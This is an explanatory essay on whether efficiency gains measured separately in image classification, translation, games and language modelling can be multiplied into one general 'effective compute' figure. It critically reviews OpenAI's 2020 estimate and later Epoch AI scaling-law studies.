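# Whether efficiency gains measured in vision, language and games add up to general effective compute

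## What effective compute means and what a single multiplier assumes

Effective compute is a measure that combines growth in the computing power used to train AI models with improvement in the methods that turn computing power into performance. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power as before and adopts a method that needs only a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute rises fiftyfold. The factor of ten compares counts of arithmetic operations, which mean the same thing whatever the model is for. The factor of five is measured on one kind of task, such as classifying photographs, predicting text or playing Go, yet researchers often use it as though it held for AI in general.

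### Training compute, performance and scaling curves

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Most research papers do not report this total, so other researchers have to estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses two methods. The first takes the FLOP needed to process one example and multiplies it by three, because learning from the example takes about twice as many additional FLOP, then multiplies the result by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. The second multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, which is commonly assumed to be 30 percent. The estimate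 for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, is 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Such totals normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

Performance has no common unit. Researchers score image classifiers by the percentage of images they label correctly, Go programs by a rating based on the games they win, and language models by loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. Equal gains on one scale need not be equal achievements either. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. The first gain cuts errors from about five hundred in ten thousand to one, while the second cuts them by less than half. Hernandez and Brown therefore held performance constant and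 compared the compute needed to reach it.

That comparison needs a scaling curve, the relation between training compute and performance for one method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured one in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of increasing size. Some of the loss can never be removed, because text is not fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining, removable loss by about 19 percent. This removable loss falls in a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it is tempting to extrapolate that line to amounts of compute that nobody has tried.

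### The efficiency gain as a sideways shift

A better method shifts the scaling curve to the left, so reaching the same performance takes less compute. The efficiency gain, A, is the old amount of compute divided by the new amount. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a language model needs three times as much compute to reach a given loss with an old algorithm as with a new one, so the new algorithm has a gain of 3. The old algorithm is the reference method, which must be specified for the gain to have any meaning.

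Effective compute is then E = A × C, where C is the compute spent on training. If the reference method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and the new method needs 2 × 10^23, the gain, A, is 5. A developer that trains a model with the new method and the full 10^24 FLOP gets one as good as the reference method would have produced with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the model's effective compute. Usually, nobody has carried out that larger training run. Hernandez and Brown described it as scaling up the methods of 2012 with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". On this definition, they estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018.

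*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure the gain from an improvement. The performance of a model trained with compute C is recorded with and without the improvement. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the unimproved method would need to match the improved model. Gundlach and colleagues instead fix the compute of the old method and find how little the new one needs to match it. The two procedures give the same number if the scaling curves of the old and new methods are parallel. Otherwise, they measure the gain at different points on the curves and can give different numbers without either being wrong.

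The shift also cannot always be read both ways, as less compute for the same performance and as more performance for the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives distillation as the exception. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute, excluding the compute that trained the teacher. This saving does not imply that a developer could use distillation to surpass its best teacher model.

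Forecasts use A as one number, and company safety policies have too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task an AI agent can complete as a function of A × C. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen quotes an OpenAI rule to run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubles. Arguments about self-accelerating AI research also use A. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms raise A, a higher A makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

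### What one number has to assume

With several domains in view, each needs its own equation:

P_j = f_j(A_j × C)

Here j stands for a domain, a family of tasks with its own data and performance measure; P_j is performance in it; f_j is the reference method's scaling curve there; and A_j is the efficiency gain since that method. The curves f_j can have any shape, so doubling compute can help by different amounts in Go and in vision. A single multiplier requires that one A can stand in for every A_j. That holds if (1) the gain is the same in every domain, (2) it is the same at every scale of compute, and (3) separate improvements multiply.

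Efficiency gains would most naturally be equal across domains if the improvements were portable. Portability is the share of a gain that remains when developers use a method outside the domain where the gain was measured. Faster chips are close to fully portable, since they speed up arithmetic whatever its purpose. Training methods vary a great deal in portability. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help on most tasks, while many improvements, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, help on only one kind. Their starkest case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. They estimate a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some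 other language benchmarks, and none on many others. A user could not predict the gain on a particular task from an average of those figures.

InstructGPT is an extreme example, and it involves training done after the main run. Changes to a network's basic design may transfer better across domains. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the progress they measured in image classification to techniques they consider relatively task-independent, though they thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on, for instance, certain kinds of reasoning. Larsen raises the case of a system that reasons better than its predecessor but retrieves knowledge worse, which is even harder to describe with a single multiplier because A_j is above 1 for reasoning and below 1 for retrieval. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar. They divide capability into a narrow kind that helps improve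 algorithms and a broad kind that matters to the economy, and in their account better algorithms can raise the narrow kind more than the broad.

For one multiplier to hold at every scale, the old and new curves must run parallel. In the simplest version, performance is P = k log C + b, a straight line in log C with slope k and height b. An improvement that raises the line by d has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(d/k). That factor doesn't depend on C, so one number is enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes progress of this kind in its main estimate and discusses what happens if k changes instead. If the slope becomes 5 percent steeper and b stays the same, the old method needs C^1.05 to match what the new one does with C. The gain is then C^0.05, which is 10 at 10^20 FLOP and about 16 at 10^24. In that case the multiplier is a function of compute, A_j(C), and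 any single figure is its value at one point. Gundlach and colleagues report a scale-dependent gain of this kind in the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues state that their calculation treats progress as independent of scale, which lets them take the measured effect of more compute as the effect of better algorithms.

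There is evidence against even the assumption that looks safest, that efficiency gains multiply. If they do, one change that halves the compute a model needs and another that cuts it to a third should together cut it to a sixth. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a small language model by putting older components back one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The separate gains, including the change of architecture, multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Once developers have tuned a component to work with the others, removing it alone makes it look more valuable than it was when it was introduced.

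### What it means for gains to "add up"

"Adding up" efficiency gains can mean two different operations, which give very different answers. When improvements work together in one system, their gains multiply, at least roughly. If a training run uses 100 units of compute, a twofold improvement reduces that to 50, and a further threefold improvement reduces it to about 17.

Efficiency gains from separate domains do not multiply unless the methods transfer, because each gain otherwise reduces only the compute used in its own domain. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute to train an image classifier and 100 to train a Go program, and a new vision method and a new Go method each bring a tenfold gain. Total compute falls from 200 units to 20, a factor of 10. For it to fall by a factor of 100, each method would also have to work in the other domain, and the gains would have to multiply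 there. If only the vision method transfers, giving a 3x gain in Go that multiplies with the Go method's gain, the total gain is 30x in Go but still 10x in vision.

The same problem arises within a single system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts whose compute requirements add. If each part uses half the budget, a tenfold improvement to one reduces the total from 100 units to 55, an overall gain of about 1.8. A tenfold improvement to both gives an overall gain of 10. Improvements multiply when they reduce the same compute requirement, and this applies to two stages of one training run as well as to vision and Go.

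When efficiency gains differ between domains, one can either average them or adjust one domain's figure for use in another. An average depends on how much weight each domain gets, which is more a judgment about what matters than a fact about algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, explicitly takes the second approach. It multiplies a baseline growth rate by a "domain transfer multiplier" because progress on the systems it forecasts may be faster or slower than in computer vision.

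### The reference method, and when the multiplier has no value

Averaging efficiency gains across domains, or applying one domain's gain to another, also assumes that the gains are measured from comparable baselines. A gain in image classification since AlexNet and a gain in Go since AlphaGo Zero, which came several years later, have different baselines. The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts language models, in which each input passes through only part of the network, and let training compute grow exponentially from one model to the next. The efficiency gain of the series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, which send every input through the whole network. Nothing new is invented after the first year,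 so the gain over LSTMs grows only because the rising compute moves the series further into the range where LSTMs do badly.

Suppose the old method's loss levels off at a floor, and its distance from the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.1. Halving the distance takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute, and halving it again takes about a million times the original amount. A new method that cut the distance to a quarter with no extra compute would therefore count as a gain of about a million, though the difference might be barely noticeable in use. Larsen objects to effective compute on this ground, citing an LSTM whose curve goes flat. If the new method passes below the floor, no amount of compute lets the old method match it, so C′ does not exist. The gain is then undefined, although people call it infinite, and E = A × C has no value either.

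The ratio depends heavily on the accuracy target well before it reaches the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu note that early image classifiers might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best recent ones, and they find that the estimated pace of progress can vary by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target is easy or hard. The gain looks modest with an easy target, which the old method can still reach, but harder targets push the ratio towards infinity.

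Hernandez and Brown met the same difficulty with new capabilities. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more, and that the factor by which modern methods beat brute-force search is astronomical. Measured gains leave out such leaps because measurement starts only once some system has reached the target. They took this as a reason to think their own figures were too low. When the comparison yields only an astronomical number, they recommend looking at the whole scaling curve.

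## OpenAI's 2020 estimate: from one image benchmark to all large training runs

The practice of multiplying growth in compute by an efficiency gain from a single domain goes back largely to Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much the compute needed to train an image classifier to one fixed accuracy had fallen. They then multiplied that gain by the growth in compute of the largest training runs, most of which by then trained systems to play games or process language. This gave their estimate of a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute between 2012 and 2018.

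### The cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy

The benchmark was ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training. A classifier's "top-5" accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the right label is among its five guesses. The version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown used reached 79.1 percent, below the 83.0 percent in the original 2012 paper. They trained open-source implementations of about fifteen later networks, most of them with the recommended settings, and recorded how many epochs, or full passes through the training photographs, each one needed to do at least as well as AlexNet.

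Training compute is then the product of the operations per photograph, the photographs per epoch and the number of epochs:

AlexNet (2012): 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90 ≈ 8.9 × 10^16

EfficientNet-b0 (2019): 0.39 billion × 1.28 million × 4 ≈ 2.0 × 10^15

These products count only the operations needed to classify the photographs. Including the operations needed to learn from them would multiply both totals by the same factor, so the ratio would still be 44. EfficientNet's designers provided the figure of four epochs by correspondence. A 44-fold gain in seven years is about five and a half doublings, and Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, at its original rate of one doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

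The gain has two parts, fewer epochs and cheaper epochs, and the balance between them varied among the record-holders.

| Network | Year | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
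| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

An epoch of GoogLeNet took about 2.6 times as much compute as an epoch of AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed only eight epochs. ShuffleNet made the opposite trade. Its designers attribute its savings largely to a sparser form of convolution, the operation image networks use to scan a picture for local patterns. A language model without convolutions cannot use that method directly, though it might well benefit from whatever lets a network learn more from each example. So even within image classification, the 44-fold total combines savings that could differ a lot in how well they transfer to other domains.

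Hernandez and Brown did not systematically isolate the causes of the gain, but they credit sparsity, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network during training), residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers), automated search for good designs, and choosing the right size of network for the target. Shrinking a ResNet-50, a 2015 network built for higher accuracy, made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level. The inventors of batch normalisation had reported a 14-fold saving at a higher accuracy. Multiplying that by the 4.3-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown credit to sparsity would give a 60-fold gain from two causes alone, more than the whole measured gain. Hernandez and Brown warned that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. In an extreme case, their ShuffleNet did not learn at all without batch normalisation.

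### How much the 44 depends on the set-up

The numerator of the ratio is the compute used to train AlexNet for 90 epochs, but the last 28 epochs raised its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, from 78.8 to 79.1 percent. Hernandez and Brown note that they would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one if AlexNet's creators had stopped after 62 epochs. About a third of the apparent progress therefore depends on that small improvement in accuracy.

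A larger effect came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the network. The usual recipe kept the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. Many of the newer networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, right after the cut, so the epoch count reflected the schedule more than the network's design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. The change was reasonable because the usual recipe was meant for much longer training than the comparison required. Still, this one setting changed some results by nearly as much as the entire efficiency gain from AlexNet to GoogLeNet.

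Other choices probably made the estimated gain too small. Only AlexNet's designers had tuned their network for AlexNet-level accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown thought further tuning of the newer networks could only increase the figure. The modern implementation of AlexNet also started from better initial values than the original, and the estimate left out savings from less precise arithmetic.

OpenAI repeated the measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, 92.9 percent, to see whether the pace depended on the target. They found a tenfold gain over about four years, a doubling time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to the first result. The agreement is shaky, because the post that accompanied the paper lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for its successor (a teraflop/s-day is a trillion FLOP per second kept up for a day). Those figures give a gain of about 23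 times, which would shorten the doubling time to roughly a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also criticizes the method as sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold, and later estimates for vision use many accuracy levels at once.

### Translation, Go and Dota

For domains other than vision, Hernandez and Brown worked from published training costs. In translation from English to French they compared the Transformer of 2017 with Seq2Seq, a system from 2014 built on LSTMs. The Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and its creators told them that it matched Seq2Seq about 20 percent of the way through:

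4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

The 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP in the numerator is the compute used to train five networks. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained five LSTMs separately and pooled their predictions to score 34.81 on BLEU, which rates a translation by its overlap with human ones. A single LSTM scored 30.59 and a pair 33.27, so going from two networks to five added about a point and a half for 2.5 times the compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of training compute, estimates that one of these LSTMs took up to 93 teraflop/s-days to train. Five times that is 465, the figure used to calculate the 61-fold gain. Some of that gain may therefore reflect how much compute the 2014 method used to add the last few points. The gain over a single LSTM is unknown, because it depends on how early in training the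 Transformer passed 30.59.

A second comparison in translation used GNMT, Google's system of 2016, and a larger Transformer that matched it 68 percent of the way through training:

1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 9

This target was higher, at 39.92 BLEU, so the 9-fold and 61-fold gains are not two stages of one trend. The 9-fold gain took one year, a doubling time of four months, and the 61-fold gain took three years, a doubling time of six months.

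The Go figure compares two DeepMind programs that learn by playing against themselves. AlphaZero's complete training took an estimated 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

It is unclear which version of AlphaGo Zero this refers to. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares AlphaZero with a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. According to the paper, DeepMind ultimately trained AlphaGo Zero for 100 times the eight hours that AlphaZero took to overtake an older program. If the 4.4 figure refers to the long run and the 390,000 steps mark parity with the three-day version, the figure of 8 compares programs of different strengths.

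AlphaGo Zero turned every Go position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board. Chess and shogi lack those symmetries, so AlphaZero gave up this advantage in all three games, including Go. It also dropped a step in which each new network had to beat the current best before it could generate training games. AlphaZero was designed to use one method for several games, and the 8-fold gain in Go does not measure how well it achieved that.

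The 5-fold gain in Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, mostly reflects the extra compute needed to develop a system while training it, rather than a new method. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five beat the world champions after ten months of training and about 770 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop is a thousand teraflops). During those months the game's publisher kept changing the rules and the researchers kept changing their own code, and more than twenty times they transferred the partly trained network into an altered set-up. They then trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version alone. Rerun took about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth as much, and won over 98 percent of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues add that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons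 of the first run.

Hernandez and Brown marked both game figures with asterisks and placed them in a "different regime" from vision and translation. The Go result covers one year and the Dota result two months, and each is more the work of a single research group than of a large scientific community. Hernandez and Brown still took the game results as a hint that efficiency progress in vision might be slow. At vision's pace, efficiency improves about 23-fold in six years. Go had already gained a factor of 8 in one year, so another factor of 3 over the next five would exceed that. Dota would need a further factor of 5.

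### Multiplying 25 by 300,000

To estimate effective compute, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the factor of 300,000 from the 2018 survey by the 25-fold efficiency gain that ShuffleNet v2 had achieved by 2018, which gives 7.5 million. They didn't use EfficientNet's 44-fold gain because it came a year later. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

OpenAI's researchers first considered comparing progress against what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget. Nobody could observe that directly. It could be approximated by having physicists who knew nothing about modern machine learning work on the problem without access to recent results, but that seemed too expensive. The researchers instead chose scaled-up 2012 methods as their baseline.

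OpenAI also restricted the product to "capabilities of interest", defined as training runs close to the largest size seen in 2018. The compute factor of 300,000 then applies by definition. The efficiency factor of 25 becomes harder to justify, because it comes from classifying photographs, while OpenAI's examples of such runs are AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and language systems. The 300,000 compares AlexNet, an image classifier, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. No single model has 7.5 million times AlexNet's effective compute in the sense of E = A × C, because the compute figure comes from AlphaGo Zero and the efficiency figure from ShuffleNet, a small network designed for mobile devices.

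Hernandez and Brown wrote that algorithmic progress has a domain-specific component and that they did not know how well the factor of 25 represented the average across AI. They thought it was more likely too low than too high, because progress had been faster in translation, Go and Dota, and because a measurement that starts from AlexNet leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. They thought the first appearance of a capability might be worth a factor of 100 or more. Including one factor of 100 would raise the product to 750 million.

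Neither argument shows that vision is a safe lower bound for AI in general. OpenAI had picked tasks that attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed that progress had been large, which favours high rates of improvement. The factor of 100 is a guess about gains that nobody measured, and a gain of that size in Go would not reduce the compute needed to train an image classifier.

### How far the product moves

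Keeping 300,000 fixed and changing only the efficiency gain gives a sense of how much the choice of domain matters.

| Efficiency gain used | Value | Product with 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 to 2018 | 25 | 7.5 million |
| Translation, observed 2014 to 2017 | 61 | 18 million |
| Translation's six-month doubling, held for six years | 4,096 | 1.2 billion |
| Go's four-month doubling, held for six years | 262,144 | 79 billion |

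The observed gain in translation changes the product by a factor of about 2.4, which is tolerable for such an estimate. Extrapolating the translation rate changes it by a factor of more than 160, and that result deserves much less trust. The rate comes from a single pair of systems, and Sutskever and colleagues described the older one as "relatively unoptimized", so its efficiency was easy to improve on. Much of the gain also came from replacing LSTMs with the Transformer, which was a one-time change. Extrapolating over the six years to 2018 also requires a reference method from 2012, two years before Seq2Seq existed, and nobody had built one.

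The ImageNet results show that a short window can give a very misleading rate even within one domain. According to the dates that OpenAI lists, MobileNet, with an 11-fold gain over AlexNet, appeared in April 2017, and ShuffleNet, with a 21-fold gain, appeared eleven weeks later. Comparing only those two networks gives a doubling time of under three months. At that rate, the gain over six years would be in the tens of millions, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain. Shorter windows have faster rates in their data, which include too few pairs to separate the effect of the domain from that of the window.

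*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects recent estimates for language models that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months, so a six-month halving time is not absurd for language. These estimates support applying a language rate to language models, but the run behind the 300,000 figure trained a system to play Go.

The compute factor also has weaknesses. OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute only to within a factor of 2 or 3. The figure of 300,000 may be accurate to within an order of magnitude as a ratio between two particular models, but it is a poor guide to later growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Using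 a larger set of models, the paper finds that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, whereas OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Over six years, those rates give growth of about 6,000-fold and 2.4-million-fold. For the years OpenAI studied, the paper finds a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. It cautions against fitting trends to record-setting models, because outliers dominate such trends.

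### From a figure about photographs to a figure about AI

People soon cited the efficiency estimate without limiting it to ImageNet. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) introduced a podcast interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, by saying that companies used about 300,000 times more computation to train the best AI systems than in 2012, and that better algorithms had made those systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Hernandez was more guarded in the interview, calling AI progress "one of the fuzzier things" to measure.

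OpenAI encouraged the general reading by comparing compute to money, saying that compute in 2012 and compute in 2019 were not equal, much as dollars from different years are not, and needed a similar adjustment for inflation. Statisticians calculate inflation from a basket of goods, but OpenAI's adjustment came from a single image benchmark. Hernandez and Brown did cite a broader measure from outside machine learning, a set of 1,892 practical optimisation problems on which commercial software had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. They attributed the smoothness of that trend partly to the number and variety of the problems.

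OpenAI planned something similar for AI. It would publicly track the most efficient systems, starting with ImageNet and translation and possibly adding other benchmarks later. OpenAI invited researchers to submit results through a page called *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), which dates from April 2020 and, as of January 2025, was last updated on 1 June 2020.

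## Image classification and language modelling measured with similar statistics

OpenAI based its 16-month doubling time on one accuracy target and about fifteen networks. Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, fitted a single equation to 124 published image classifiers of widely differing accuracy and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to 231 language models and found a halving time of about eight months. The two rates are nearly the same even though the studies used very different measures of performance, but this agreement does not by itself establish a rate for AI in general.

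### Reading a doubling time off a scaling law

The method works out how many years of progress are worth one doubling of compute. In its simplest form, loss, L, falls as a power of training compute, C, and also falls steadily with publication date, t, in years:

L = K × C^(−a) × e^(−bt)

K is a constant, a measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how much a later date helps when compute stays the same. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−a), and waiting T years multiplies it by e^(−bT). The two are equal when

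T = (a / b) × ln 2

T is the doubling time of the efficiency gain. The value of b is inferred from the improvement over time that growth in compute does not explain, so an error in a also affects the estimate of T.

Erdil and Besiroglu used top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which a classifier's first guess is right. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, they used the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With their estimates filled in, and leaving out random error, the equation is

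P = σ(0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln C) × σ(1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln D)

P is accuracy, t is years since 2012, and C and D are training compute and number of training images, both as multiples of AlexNet's. Because the two factors multiply, a shortage of either compute or data can limit accuracy. For AlexNet, t, ln C and ln D are all zero and the equation gives 61 percent, close to the roughly 63 percent it achieved. With the same compute and images in 2020, it gives 78 percent. The ratio 0.154/0.159 implies a doubling time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, which gave a mean of 8.95 months and a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

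For language, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

L = K × N^(−a) × e^(−bt) + M × D^(−c) × e^(−dt)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. K and M are constants that differ between benchmarks. The terms containing t let each parameter and token count for more as methods improve. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

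Ho and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They collected perplexities on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, and compared about 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gave a median of 8.4 months.

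| | Image classification | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 124 | 231 |
| Yardstick | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Perplexity on three sets of text |
| Doubling time, first version | 9.0 months (95% interval 3.6 to 25.4) | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) |
| Doubling time, revised | None | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Share of progress from algorithms | 25 to 70% | 5 to 40% |
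| Share from scaling | Compute 30 to 55%, data up to 28% | Compute and data together 60 to 95% |

### Who gets the credit for progress

The shares in the table come from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among interacting causes. Going from AlexNet to a later network changes the date, the compute and the data. The accuracy each change adds depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the method averages over every possible order.

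The share of improvement attributed to algorithms depends heavily on which two systems are compared. Algorithms account for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, an image classifier that used the same amount of data, but only 25 percent from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network that used far more. In the revised language results, they account for about 44 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 5 percent from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later. Similar doubling times can therefore go with very different shares, because the shares also depend on how fast developers were adding compute and data.

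The efficiency gains also come from different sources in the two studies. In vision, nearly all of the algorithmic progress is better use of compute, which explains 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as better use of data. In language, the revised estimates put b at about zero and d at 0.038, so almost all of the gain comes from better use of data. Epoch AI treats this split as weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse it. Even so, the two headline figures measure somewhat different things, because the nine-month figure for vision counts only gains in the use of compute, with data as a separate input, while the language figure combines gains from parameters and data. Ho and colleagues also cannot distinguish better use of data from better data.

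### Whitfill's objection and the wider interval

Both equations assume that efficiency depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this could badly distort the language estimate, because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

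Suppose that laboratories with better methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without more. Their models then perform better than their small datasets alone would allow, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and makes c too low. It also makes d too high, because the fit attributes improvement caused by larger datasets to the passage of time. Both errors exaggerate progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the bias is reversed. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible.

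Whitfill simulated results to see how large the effect could be, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the language study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 93 percent a year when method quality and dataset size had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5 percent when the correlation was +0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to guess.

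There is some evidence that the actual bias exaggerates progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed put c at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Since the rate of progress in data efficiency is d/c, Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the published rate is about nine times too high. With an error that large, a published doubling time of eight months should be six years. Whitfill warns that the two values of c could differ for many other reasons. One, suggested by Ho and colleagues, is that about 80 percent of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. That would explain the low value without any selection by laboratories, but if c is too low for any reason, d/c is too high unless d is too low as well.

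Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later conceded in a review for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and that the objection could be devastating. He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, though he calls the evidence shoddy.

Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, but according to Epoch AI it changed the numbers little. The interval widened because Ho and colleagues rechecked their data before publishing the final version, corrected mistakes and changed how they pooled results from different forms of the equation, giving more weight to disagreement between the forms. The preferred form now gave 6.1 months. The pooled median was 7.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The paper's summary rounds the interval to 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.5x and 64x. The rounding matters at the fast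 end, because 1.7 months would mean about 130x a year.

Other reasonable choices also change the central figure. Ho and colleagues measured training data by the size of the dataset. Counting every token a model sees instead, including repeats, shortens the preferred estimate from 6.1 to 3.0 months. They also compared models of similar perplexity directly, much as OpenAI had done with image classifiers, and got 11.7 months at one level of performance and 16.6 at another. Both figures imply slower progress than the headline rate, but Ho and colleagues put little weight on them because few models were available for each.

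### What the agreement between vision and language shows

The case for a general rate is that independent measurements are unlikely to agree by accident. In the same review, Ho doubts it is a coincidence that several ways of measuring progress in language models all find it to be fast, and he says the figures for vision fit as well. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the estimates of 16, 9 and 8 months together to support a single effective-compute term, but acknowledges that the term omits many important features of algorithmic progress.

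However, the intervals are too wide for the close match to mean much. The vision result is compatible with yearly gains from about 1.4x to 10x, and the language result with gains from 1.5x to 64x. Estimates this noisy would usually differ by more than a month even if the true rates were identical, so their closeness is partly luck. The match also depends on which language estimate is used. Over ten years, a nine-month doubling time gives a gain of about 10,000x, while the revised preferred estimate of 6.1 months gives more than 800,000x.

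The two measurements are also not very independent. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both, and the equations make the same main assumptions: steady exponential progress, equal methods across laboratories and, in the main versions, the same gain at every scale. Whitfill's objection therefore applies to vision too, and the same kind of selection could push both rates in the same direction.

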